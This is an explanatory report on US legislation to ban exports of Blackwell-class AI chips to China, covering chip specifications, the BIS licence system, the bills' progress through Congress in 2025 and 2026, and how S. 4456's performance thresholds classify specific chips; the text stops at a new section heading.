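# Statutory export bans on AI chip generations: effectiveness and supply redirection

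## AI chips, chip generations and the export licence system

Since October 2022, companies have needed a United States government licence to sell the most capable AI chips to China. The Commerce Department sets the terms of this requirement, and has tightened and loosened them several times under two presidents. Congress is now trying to take part of the decision away from the department. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill, would ban chipmakers from selling chips comparable to Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation to China and other named countries for at least 18 months. By 9 December 2026, the act was in the final House text of the annual defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), but neither chamber had voted. Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

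Under a statutory ban, Congress prohibits the export, and officials must refuse the licence whatever they think of the sale. The ban's effect would depend partly on the chips and partly on the licence system that already covers them.

### What an AI chip does

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to perform the enormous numbers of multiplications and additions that AI models require, most of which can run in parallel. The leading chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs) and are still called GPUs. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, divides their work into training (developing a model by processing vast datasets) and inference (running the finished model for its users).

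Both jobs quickly outgrow a single chip. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model) for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H200, from the generation before Blackwell, performs at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so one H200 would need about 144 years. Finishing in a month would take about 1,700 of them at full rated speed. Real training runs usually get less than half of that speed, so 4,000 chips is more realistic, and the largest models need far more computation. The chips must also exchange results constantly, which is why Nvidia describes AI data centres as thousands of GPUs working as a single machine.

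Memory is often the tighter limit in inference. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so the parameters alone require eight chips. The chips must also read parameters from memory for each new token, so a chip with fast arithmetic and slow memory is idle much of the time. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports in *NVIDIA H200 SXM* that the H200 has the same arithmetic speed as its predecessor, the H100, but 43% more memory bandwidth, and produces markedly more tokens per second when memory is the limit.

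### What separates one generation from the next

A chip generation is a family of chips that share one design. Nvidia's Hopper generation includes the H100, the H200 and the H20, a weaker version for China. The next generation, Blackwell, includes the B200 and B300. Its successor, Rubin, is now going into full production. Engineers compare generations mainly by arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth (how fast data moves between the memory and the processor), the speed of the links between chips, and the energy used per operation.

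| | Hopper (H200) | Blackwell (B300) | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed, trillion operations per second | 1,979 | 4,500 | 17,500 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 141 | 268 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 4.8 | 8 | 19.2 to 22 |
| Links to other chips, terabytes per second | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3 to 3.6 |
| Energy per 8-bit operation, picojoules | 0.35 | 0.27 | under 0.15 |

Data sheets report speeds in different ways. Nvidia often advertises speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the headline figure, but the table uses the lower, dense speeds. Link speeds in the table count traffic in both directions, whereas SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* counts only one and so lists 0.9 TB/s for the B300. Rubin's figures are ranges because Nvidia gives two sets, the higher of which it marks as preliminary.

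An H200 draws up to 700 watts and a B300, a Blackwell chip, up to 1,200. The B300 does 2.3 times the work for 1.7 times the power, so it uses only about a quarter less energy per operation. Nvidia plans on 40,000 Rubin chips in a 100-megawatt data centre, or 2,500 watts per chip including everything else on the site. Even with that overhead counted for Rubin and not for the B300, Rubin needs roughly half as much energy per operation.

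A buyer who cannot get a B300 needs 2.3 H200s to match its 8-bit performance. These draw about 1,600 watts in total and require more servers and cabling. Losing access to a generation therefore makes computing more expensive, but it does not rule out any particular model as long as older chips are sold in quantity. The penalty grows as new generations appear, and matching one Rubin chip takes nearly nine H200s. It also depends on the workload. Blackwell chips such as the B300 can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which Hopper chips such as the H200 cannot do. Where a model tolerates this lower precision, a B300 is nearly seven times as fast as an H200 working in 8-bit.

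Newer chips in a family do not always improve on older ones in every respect. An eight-chip board of B300s is 50% faster than a board of B200s on 4-bit arithmetic, but its advertised speed on 8-bit whole numbers is 3,000 trillion operations a second, compared with 72,000 trillion for the B200 board. A legislator who wants to ban "Blackwell" chips has to translate that product name into measurements. The main measurement in US rules is total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on.

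### From the statute to the licence

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations. Congress has delegated much of its power over exports to the President, and for goods with both civilian and military uses it did so in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains. The act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019), requires the President to control exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country to a new user or use.

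The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, runs the export licence system day to day. It writes the Export Administration Regulations, which include a coded list of sensitive goods called the Commerce Control List. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls* places advanced AI chips under code 3A090, and computers and electronic assemblies that contain them under 4A090. The second code matters because customers often buy whole servers, which a control on chips alone would not cover. For example, the server in Nvidia's *DGX B200 Datasheet* (2026) contains eight Blackwell chips with their memory and links, and draws up to 14.3 kilowatts.

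The code classifies the item, and the destination then determines whether the sale needs a licence. Advanced AI chips need a licence to go to China, which is in the group of countries under a US arms embargo that BIS labels D:5. They also need one for many other destinations. A BIS rule of 19 November 2026 restored the requirement for two further country groups and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. BIS saw a risk of diversion in these five countries, meaning that legally exported chips could be moved on to buyers who could not have received them directly. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion in the five countries for qualifying buyers with US headquarters.

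The exporter then applies to BIS. For the most advanced chips and servers, the Export Administration Regulations call for purchase orders with the application, so the exporter must arrange a sale before applying. BIS chairs a review in which the Defense Department, the State Department and other agencies take part (Congressional Research Service, 2020). In ECRA, Congress expressed the view that a decision should generally take no more than 30 days, and it prohibited any fee for considering an application. BIS can attach conditions to a licence and can later suspend or revoke it.

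Whether an export licence application succeeds depends mostly on the review policy that BIS has announced for the item and the destination. Under a presumption of denial, the agencies refuse an application unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, and some lawyers regard this as an export ban in practice. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its merits. Exporters need a licence under either policy, so the licence requirement alone is a poor guide to whether chips will ship. In January 2026 BIS moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China, but kept the more powerful Blackwell chips under a presumption of denial.

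BIS made that change by amending its own regulation. ECRA requires the Commerce Secretary to deny a licence for any activity that would make a material contribution to nuclear explosive devices, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons, but it has no such requirement for AI chips going to China. A statutory ban on Blackwell would apply the same kind of mandatory denial to a commercial product.

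### Listed buyers and chips made abroad

Some controls apply to particular customers. ECRA directs the Commerce Department to keep a list of foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security, and BIS's main list of such buyers is the Entity List. A listed company can need a licence for goods that other companies in the same country import without one. For AI chips, BIS also considers who owns the buyer. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that since November 2023 an exporter has needed a licence to supply any company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the buyer operates elsewhere. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore faces the same requirement as its parent.

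These provisions concern the possession of chips. For years BIS held that renting computing power over a network was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009. The November 2026 rule limits such rentals by requiring exporters to obtain a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides computing power above a set threshold to companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country.

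American companies design the leading AI chips, but TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and a finished chip can go from there to a server factory and on to a customer without ever entering the United States. US export rules still cover a foreign-made item if it contains more than a minimal share of American content. Under the foreign direct product rule, they also cover an item made directly from certain US technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment derives from such technology. Nvidia's chips fall under this rule because their design is American and so are some of the machines TSMC uses. The version of the rule for advanced computing applies to destinations worldwide, and BIS kept that scope in November 2026.

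The foreign direct product rule gives the United States jurisdiction over the chip and a basis for penalties, but it does not station American customs officers at foreign ports. The US government depends on the exporter's paperwork, local authorities and its own investigators to find out when a server leaves Malaysia for China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) built most of its chip controls in two steps. In October 2022, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced controls on advanced chips, computers containing them and certain chip-making equipment, and widened the controls on foreign-made goods for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) reports that the licence requirement applied only to China, with a presumption of denial and a narrow exception for some American and allied companies operating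 there. The test for a controlled chip included the rate at which it exchanged data with other chips, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*, and a designer could keep a chip below the threshold by slowing those links. BIS therefore revised the test in October 2023 with a second rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which replaced the transfer rate with reliance on processing speed and speed per unit of chip area, and extended the licence requirement to many more countries.

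### What a law could add

BIS already presumes denial for Blackwell chips bound for China, so a statutory ban would probably stop few shipments on the day it took effect. It would mainly constrain later decisions by the executive, which has recently changed chip export policy several times without a vote in Congress. According to Khawam, the Trump administration announced a ban on H20 sales in April 2025, reversed it within months, and in December 2025 announced that it would permit sales of the much stronger H200. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration, lasted four months before BIS stopped enforcing it. A statutory ban would keep the strongest chips restricted even if the White House changed its position, but Khawam objects that it would also remain in force after the reasons for it had gone.

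A durable ban achieves little, however, if Chinese laboratories can get the computing power another way. Congress acknowledged in ECRA that one-sided controls on goods "widely available from foreign sources generally are less effective", and people close to the policy disagree about how far that applies to AI chips. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, has called China's lack of advanced chips and its inability to make them at scale the central bottleneck in its effort to overtake the United States in AI. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, argued that strict controls hand the market to Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and push China towards self-sufficiency. A Chinese laboratory that cannot order a B300 might buy a weaker chip, pay a smuggler, rent machines in a third country or turn to Huawei. The ban's effect depends on how much computing power the laboratory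 can still get through these four routes.

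## The bills in Congress, 2025 to 2026

The proposed ban on Blackwell sales grew out of a milder proposal in 2025, when a group of senators wanted chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling any to China. By early 2026 the leading bill prohibited the sales outright. The sponsors of both measures attached them to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. The leaders of each chamber must give a free-standing bill floor time, so a lobby can block it by winning over one of them. Congress votes on a measure inside the defence bill along with the rest of the package.

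### First refusal for American buyers

The earlier bill was the GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence). To get a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China or another country of concern, an exporter would have had to certify that American customers had already had the chance to buy them. While American demand exceeded what Nvidia could produce, the rule would have worked almost like a ban, because American buyers would have wanted nearly every chip. In a glut, exporters would have had to do little more than file paperwork.

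The Senate passed GAIN AI in October 2025 as part of its defence bill for fiscal year 2026. The House bill had no equivalent, so the decision fell to the negotiators who merged the two. According to *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it*, the technology industry was split. Microsoft, a large buyer of AI chips that would have moved up the queue, supported the measure, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it. The Business Times reports that Nvidia led the lobbying campaign against GAIN AI, with White House support. The negotiators left the measure out of the final text in December.

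### From a freeze to a ban

Two tougher bills appeared the same month. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced one of them, the SAFE CHIPS Act. It would have required the Commerce Department to refuse licences for 30 months for any AI chip more powerful than those China could already buy, which at the time meant Nvidia's H20 and similar products. After that, the department could have loosened its rules, but only after briefing Congress. Within days of the bill being introduced, President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales, which the bill would have blocked.

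Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act later in December. He modeled it on the process for arms sales, in which the executive notifies Congress of major sales and Congress can vote to stop them. Mast wanted Congress to have a similar power over AI chips bound for adversaries. A bipartisan agreement in his committee added a two-year ban on selling Blackwell chips to China. The committee also let the White House add countries to the list, a change Mast said he had made with technical help from the administration.

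The committee approved the bill in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*. Republicans Rich McCormick of Georgia and Andy Barr of Kentucky voted against it, and Darrell Issa, a California Republican, voted "present". The bill passed by this wide margin despite heavy attacks from the President's own side. Sacks, the White House AI adviser, and the activist Laura Loomer opposed it, and many Trump supporters saw it as an attempt to weaken his authority. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican on the committee, complained that influencers working for foreign governments and corporate lobbyists had spread "lies and half-truths" about it.

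The committee's ban was also narrower than the freeze Ricketts and Coons had proposed. It applied to Blackwell but still allowed licensed sales of the H200, subject to review by Congress. Republicans could vote for it without directly reversing what Trump had announced a few weeks earlier, which probably won it more votes.

### Into the defence bill

The committee vote did not guarantee the bill a vote in the full House. Steve Scalise, the majority leader, had a large say in whether it got one, and in January he had not taken a position. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had also championed GAIN AI, introduced a Senate version, S. 4456, in April. He and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, then pressed to include it in the defence bill for fiscal year 2027.

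In July, senators put the AI OVERWATCH Act into the manager's amendment, a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill agree to offer together. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) credits Banks with securing its inclusion. The package also contained the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track their chips abroad, and the MATCH Act, which aims to make allies restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The Senate version cut the Blackwell ban from two years to 18 months, according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a news report that the senator's office reposted. The administration had not yet taken a public position on the three bills.

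The defence bill then met opposition unrelated to chips. On 14 July, Senate Democrats voted against opening debate on it because they objected to the Iran war and the bill's cost. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). That version contained the SAVE America Act, a voter-eligibility measure (Ripon Advance, 2026, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*). In mid-October, the Senate text was still the one that its Armed Services Committee had approved in June (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

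In September, Nvidia and AMD, its main American rival in AI chips, used the delay to lobby the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, as Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. The two companies compete for the same customers, but a ban defined by performance would apply to both. Their campaign coincided with a meeting between Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Warren and other Senate Democrats held a news conference about the meeting (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). Warren also asked Trump to confirm that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, would not take part in the negotiations.

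### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

In the autumn, US prosecutors were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, had taken part in smuggling Nvidia products to China. They alleged in an indictment that it had facilitated diversion. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. In November, Huang confirmed a past relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials allege to be a Chinese spy.

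Banks and Warren responded on 9 November with a joint statement calling on Congress to pass the AI OVERWATCH Act as part of the defence bill. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026), lawmakers and advocates said the news made passage more likely. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit group that supports the bills, said the remaining hurdle was the White House, and that siding with Nvidia against Congress would now hurt it politically. MacKenzie had an interest in making passage look likely, but the argument was plausible. White House support had helped Nvidia defeat GAIN AI a year earlier, but this time the White House declined to comment on the bills.

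House lawmakers questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and two days later he testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee. There he conceded that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Until the Justice Department brought smuggling indictments in 2025, he and Nvidia had argued that no such trade existed. Huang said the smuggling happened further down the supply chain, after server makers had built Nvidia's chips into their machines and sold them. He said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. A Justice Department official said the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

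Senators of both parties were hostile. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the committee, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Warren accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors to justify his sales to China, and asked why the government had let him make them. Nvidia said afterwards that the testimony had made clear its compliance with export law. Senators also asked Huang about his relationship with Trump, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

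Scott's consent mattered more to the ban than anything Huang said that day. Scott chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which has jurisdiction over export controls, and his approval allowed negotiators to put the three bills into the defence bill. The Business Times attributes the momentum behind the package to the new criticism of Huang and Nvidia, but reports that Scott gave his approval before the hearing began. The bills had been in the Senate package since July. The scandal seems to have removed obstacles from a measure that already had wide support.

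Most of the autumn's evidence also concerned smuggling, which is already illegal. A law that orders officials to refuse licences does not directly stop people from shipping servers to China without one. Of the three bills, the Chip Security Act addresses smuggling most directly. The AI OVERWATCH Act benefited from being in the same package, and from a broader suspicion that neither Nvidia nor the administration could be trusted with the decision.

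### Status on 9 December 2026

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. The committee said the text came from its own June bill and the bill the House passed in July, so the negotiators were not working from a version the full Senate had approved. The 42 to 2 vote in January therefore remained the clearest test of support for the ban as a separate measure.

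The bills differ in how firmly they would bind the executive:

| | Chips | Countries | Duration | Who may lift it | Fate by 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Advanced AI chips | China and other countries of concern | No fixed term; a condition on each licence | The exporter, by showing that US buyers had first refusal | Passed the Senate in October 2025; negotiators dropped it in December 2025 |
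| SAFE CHIPS Act | Chips stronger than those China could already buy in early December 2025 | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | 30 months | Congress; after 30 months the Commerce Department, once it has briefed Congress | Not among the three chip bills in the defence bill |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, House committee version | Blackwell and comparable chips | China and other countries of concern; the White House may add more | 2 years | Congress, until the term ends | Approved in committee, 42 to 2, January 2026 |
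| AI OVERWATCH Act, defence bill version | Blackwell and comparable chips | China and other countries of concern | At least 18 months | Congress, until the term ends | In the negotiated text; no vote in either chamber |

The delay in passing the bill offsets the cut to 18 months. A two-year ban enacted in January 2026 would have run until January 2028. If Trump signs the defence bill in December 2026 and the 18 months begin then, the ban will last until about June 2028, roughly when the SAFE CHIPS freeze would have ended if Congress had passed it at once.

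As of 9 December, both chambers still had to approve the text, and Trump then had to sign it. He could in theory veto it over the chip provisions, but he would also be rejecting many unrelated measures. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also covers the State Department, the intelligence agencies, water projects and forests. Trump vetoed the defence bill once before, in December 2020, and Congress overrode him. White House spokesman Matthew Middleton said on 3 December that the most advanced American chips must go to American innovators and not to "Chinese shell companies". That position is compatible with a Blackwell ban but does not endorse one.

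### The case for the ban

Supporters share Pottinger's view that chips are what China's AI developers most lack. During the January committee debate, Americans for Responsible Innovation gave Republicans a fact sheet that cited China's admission that it could not beat the United States in AI without better chips. If that is right, selling Blackwell chips would ease China's worst shortage, and the United States could not take the chips back later. Warren also made a military argument, telling the hearing that she had not met an American of either party who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology against the United States.

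Supporters fall into two camps on why Congress should legislate when BIS already presumes denial for Blackwell. Warren's argument rests on distrust of the executive. She says Huang and his friends in the administration stand to profit from sales to China, and the administration's reversals on the H20 and H200 lend her argument some support. Huang testified that Trump had telephoned him twice while he was briefly out of his job, and that Vice President Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. A statute would prevent such contacts from influencing at least one decision.

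Republican sponsors argue nearly the opposite. Davidson said that the AI OVERWATCH Act carries out Trump's plan for American companies to lead the world, and supporters say it would speed up exports to allies. Mast describes congressional review as ordinary oversight of an arms race and argues that legislators should know what "the AI arms dealers want to sell to our adversaries". The ban can attract both members who want to restrain Trump and members who say they are helping him. This broad support has helped in committee, but the two groups may disagree when the 18 months run out and Congress has to decide whether to renew the ban.

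### The case against it

Opponents mainly argue that selling American chips to Chinese companies keeps those companies dependent on American technology, which is the reasoning behind Sacks's warning about Huawei. A Chinese company that buys the chips trains its engineers on American tools and writes its programs for them, which makes a later switch to Huawei harder. Its purchases also fund Nvidia's next design. If Congress closes the market, they argue, the company has to switch, and its purchases help Huawei improve instead. Some opponents add that the chips Washington would permit are not the most advanced, according to Axios. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that counts Nvidia among its members, says the bills could weaken American competitiveness and complicate export policy. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, likewise urged legislators not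 to harm the AI chip industry through the defence bill.

Dependence works in this way only if Chinese buyers keep choosing American chips when they can get them, and put less effort into domestic ones as a result. If Beijing intends to build its own chip industry regardless, American sales would add to China's computing power in the meantime and give the United States little lasting influence.

A second objection is that a statutory ban limits presidential authority. A president who controls licences can offer or withhold them in negotiations with Beijing, and can respond quickly if a Chinese chip overtakes the one he is restricting. Under a statutory ban, he could not offer Blackwell chips while the ban lasted, whatever China might offer in return. Supporters would answer that this is the ban's purpose, since they do not want a president to bargain with the chips.

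Beijing's objection is economic and covers all three bills. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said in July that markets and business choices had built the world's supply chains, and that "arbitrary disruption" of them serves nobody (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The argument also has some force outside China, because chipmakers and equipment suppliers in allied countries planned their factories around customers whom Congress now wants to cut off. But Liu's statement does not address the military uses that worry the sponsors, and it treats the technology as a purely commercial matter, though both governments regard it as strategic.

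At the December hearing, Huang argued more narrowly that American companies should be able to compete abroad with older generations of technology, provided the US government permits the sales. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, called this "totally unacceptable". His argument is hard to use against a temporary ban on Blackwell, which is Nvidia's current generation and will be an older one by mid-2028. It is a more serious objection to the other half of the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review licences for less powerful chips such as the H200. How much Nvidia stands to gain or lose from the bill therefore depends heavily on which chips Congress bans and which it only reviews.

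## How a law decides which chips belong to a banned generation

S. 4456, the version of the *AI OVERWATCH Act* that Senator Banks introduced on 30 April 2026, identifies the chips it covers by their calculating speed, their speed per square millimetre, and when they first went on sale (U.S. Senate, 2026). The word "Blackwell" does not appear in the bill, though supporters and journalists use it as shorthand. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the act, writes of "Blackwell-class" chips, and The Business Times of "Blackwell-caliber" ones. A ban on a product name would miss AMD's equivalents, and Nvidia could escape it by renaming the chip.

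Mast's original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), had only one set of thresholds, above which Congress could review an export licence. In January 2026, the House committee added a higher set, above which officials must refuse a licence. S. 4456 has both sets. In June, Mast proposed adding the same numbers to the House defence bill in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

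The negotiated defence bill of 8 December would impose the ban for "at least 18 months", according to Banks's summary in WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026), whereas S. 4456 sets no end date. For less advanced chips, the negotiated version also requires the Commerce Department to certify that a sale would not divert foundry capacity (space in the factories that make chips) or help unauthorised users access the chips remotely, and S. 4456 has neither condition. The figures in S. 4456 show how such a ban would work, but Congress may vote on different ones, because the summary gives no thresholds.

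### The two measurements

Both measurements come from BIS's entry for advanced chips, code 3A090. S. 4456 adopts the definitions as they stood on 1 January 2026, so BIS could not loosen the ban by redefining the units.

AI chips spend most of their time repeating one step, in which they multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. Total processing performance (TPP) counts these steps and weights them by the length of the numbers:

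TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length

The 2 in the formula reflects the industry convention of counting multiplication and addition as separate operations. Data sheets also count this way, so multiplying a chip's advertised speed by the bit length gives its TPP. The H200 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits it performs half as many operations on numbers twice as long, so the result is the same. The speed must be the dense figure, which excludes gains from sparsity. If a chip handles several number formats, its TPP is the highest result.

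Performance density relates that score to the size of the chip:

Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the logic dies in square millimetres

A die is a single piece of silicon, and one chip package may hold several. Only logic dies with modern, three-dimensional transistors count towards the area, which excludes the memory stacks beside them. The H200 has one logic die of 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 19.4.

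A density test makes it harder to evade the rule by splitting a chip. If TPP were the only test, Nvidia could cut a Blackwell chip in half and sell two chips, each with half the TPP. Each half would also have half the area, so its density would be unchanged.

### Covered and restricted chips

S. 4456 creates two tiers. BIS could license a covered chip for a country of concern only after sending the application to Congress, and it would have to refuse every licence for a restricted chip. Meeting any one test in a column puts a chip in that tier:

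| | Covered | Restricted, whatever its age | Restricted, if first marketed after 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed alone | TPP of 4,800 | TPP of 21,000 | TPP of 4,800 |
| Speed with density | TPP of 2,400 and density of 1.6, or TPP of 1,600 and density of 3.2 | TPP of 1,600 and density of 21 | TPP of 2,400 and density of 1.6, or TPP of 1,600 and density of 3.2 |
| Memory and links | 1,400 GB/s to memory, 1,100 GB/s to other chips, or 1,700 GB/s for the two together | No test | No test |

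All figures are minimums. The covered tier also includes anything BIS classifies under 3A090 or its companion code for computers, 4A090. Both tiers include servers and other products that contain the chips.

Six chips show how the tests work. Five are on the market, and the sixth, the B30A, is a smaller Blackwell chip that Nvidia proposed for China in 2025.

| Chip | Fastest dense speed, trillion operations per second | TPP | Logic area, mm² | Density | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Tier under S. 4456 |
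|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 (8-bit) | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Covered |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 4,800 | Covered |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 (8-bit) | 20,919 | about 2,400 | about 9 | 6,000 | Covered |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 (8-bit) | 36,000 | about 1,600 | about 22 | 8,000 | Restricted |
| Nvidia B300 | 13,500 (4-bit) | 54,000 | about 1,600 | about 34 | 8,000 | Restricted |
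| Nvidia B30A | 6,750 (4-bit) | 27,000 | about 800 | about 34 | 4,000 | Restricted |

The speeds are the manufacturers' own figures, except for the B30A, which is assumed to be half of a B300. Areas marked "about" are estimates, so their densities are approximate too.

### A line drawn just above the MI325X

The MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, which is 81 points, or 0.4%, below the 21,000 at which a chip becomes restricted. TPP rises in proportion to clock speed, and the chip runs at up to 2,100 megahertz, so another 8 or 9 megahertz would have put it over the line. The H200's TPP is 25% below the threshold, but its density of 19.4 is only about 7% below the limit of 21.

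These margins are narrow because the number comes from a rule written around the same two products. In January 2026, BIS introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, a range that includes the H200 and the MI325X. S. 4456 would start its ban at the upper limit of what the administration would consider selling. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), published by Banks's office, describes the act as codifying the controls in "the H200 rule".

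The threshold therefore reflects political compromise at least as much as a judgement about which chips are dangerous. That compromise had shifted within a few months, as an amendment printed in the Congressional Record (2025) shows. The amendment declared a policy of denying licences for the most powerful AI chips, including any with a TPP of 4,800 or above. The H200's TPP is more than three times that, yet under S. 4456 it would be only a covered chip. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* likewise lists the H200 and the MI325X among the chips whose sale Congress could block under the House bill.

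Whether the MI325X is restricted also depends on which dies count toward its density. AMD builds the chip from eight small compute dies on top of four larger base dies that handle memory and communication. Its density is about 9 with all twelve counted, but it would be about 23, and the chip would be restricted, if only the compute dies counted. S. 4456 fixes the method of calculation as of January 2026, which prevents BIS from loosening the ban and also protects AMD from a later change of method.

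### How the date test works

A fixed threshold gives companies a reason to design chips that fall just short of it, as Nvidia did with the H20 after BIS tightened its rules in 2023. Suppose that in 2027 Nvidia designed a chip with a TPP of 20,900 and two dies with a total area of 1,600 square millimetres. Its density would be 13, and it would fall below both of the higher thresholds. If those were the only tests, BIS could license it for China.

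The date test removes this option. The chip would first go on sale after 1 January 2026, so its TPP threshold would be 4,800 instead of 21,000, and BIS would have to refuse the licence. To stay out of the restricted tier, Nvidia could bring the TPP below 4,800 and the density below 1.6. But a chip with a TPP of 4,700 would need more than 2,900 square millimetres of logic, three and a half times as much as an H200, which would make it far too expensive for its speed. The more practical choice is a TPP just under 2,400 and a density under 3.2, which is roughly an H20.

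Under such a ban, BIS could license the H200 but would have to refuse a new chip with a third of its speed. The set of chips it could license would also shrink as Nvidia and AMD replace older designs with newer ones. The ban could eventually cover nearly every data-centre chip still in production, without any further decision by Congress.

S. 4456 does not define "first marketed for sale". Nvidia often announces a chip many months before delivering it, and manufacturers sometimes revise a product without renaming it. If Nvidia gave the H200 faster memory in 2027, it could argue that this was still the chip it had launched in 2023. BIS would have to decide without guidance from the bill.

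### Why the H20 is a covered chip

The H20 falls just below every threshold for computing performance. Its TPP of 2,368 is 32 below the threshold of 2,400, and its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 that applies to slower chips. Khawam reached the same conclusion about the House committee's version, but thought the memory test might still apply. By Nvidia's published figures, it does apply, because the H20 moves 4,000 gigabytes a second between memory and processor, nearly three times the threshold of 1,400.

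The H20 has 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but 83% of its memory bandwidth. Inference is often limited more by memory bandwidth than by arithmetic speed, so the H20 runs large models respectably but trains them poorly. A test based on arithmetic speed alone would classify it as a minor product.

S. 4456 applies this reasoning only to the covered tier. Neither the tests for restricted chips nor the date test mentions memory. Nvidia could therefore combine the H20's arithmetic performance with the memory system of its new Rubin generation, which provides 19,200 GB/s or more, and sell the result in 2027 as a covered chip. When memory bandwidth is the limit, such a chip could generate text about four times as fast as an H200. The advantage would shrink for a company serving many users at once, because the chip then does more calculation each time it reads the model's parameters, and its weak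 arithmetic performance becomes the bottleneck. Khawam's claim that future chips "cannot be designed around the rules" is largely true of arithmetic but not of memory. The drafters could have copied the memory limit in BIS's January 2026 rule.

### Chips that are not for data centres

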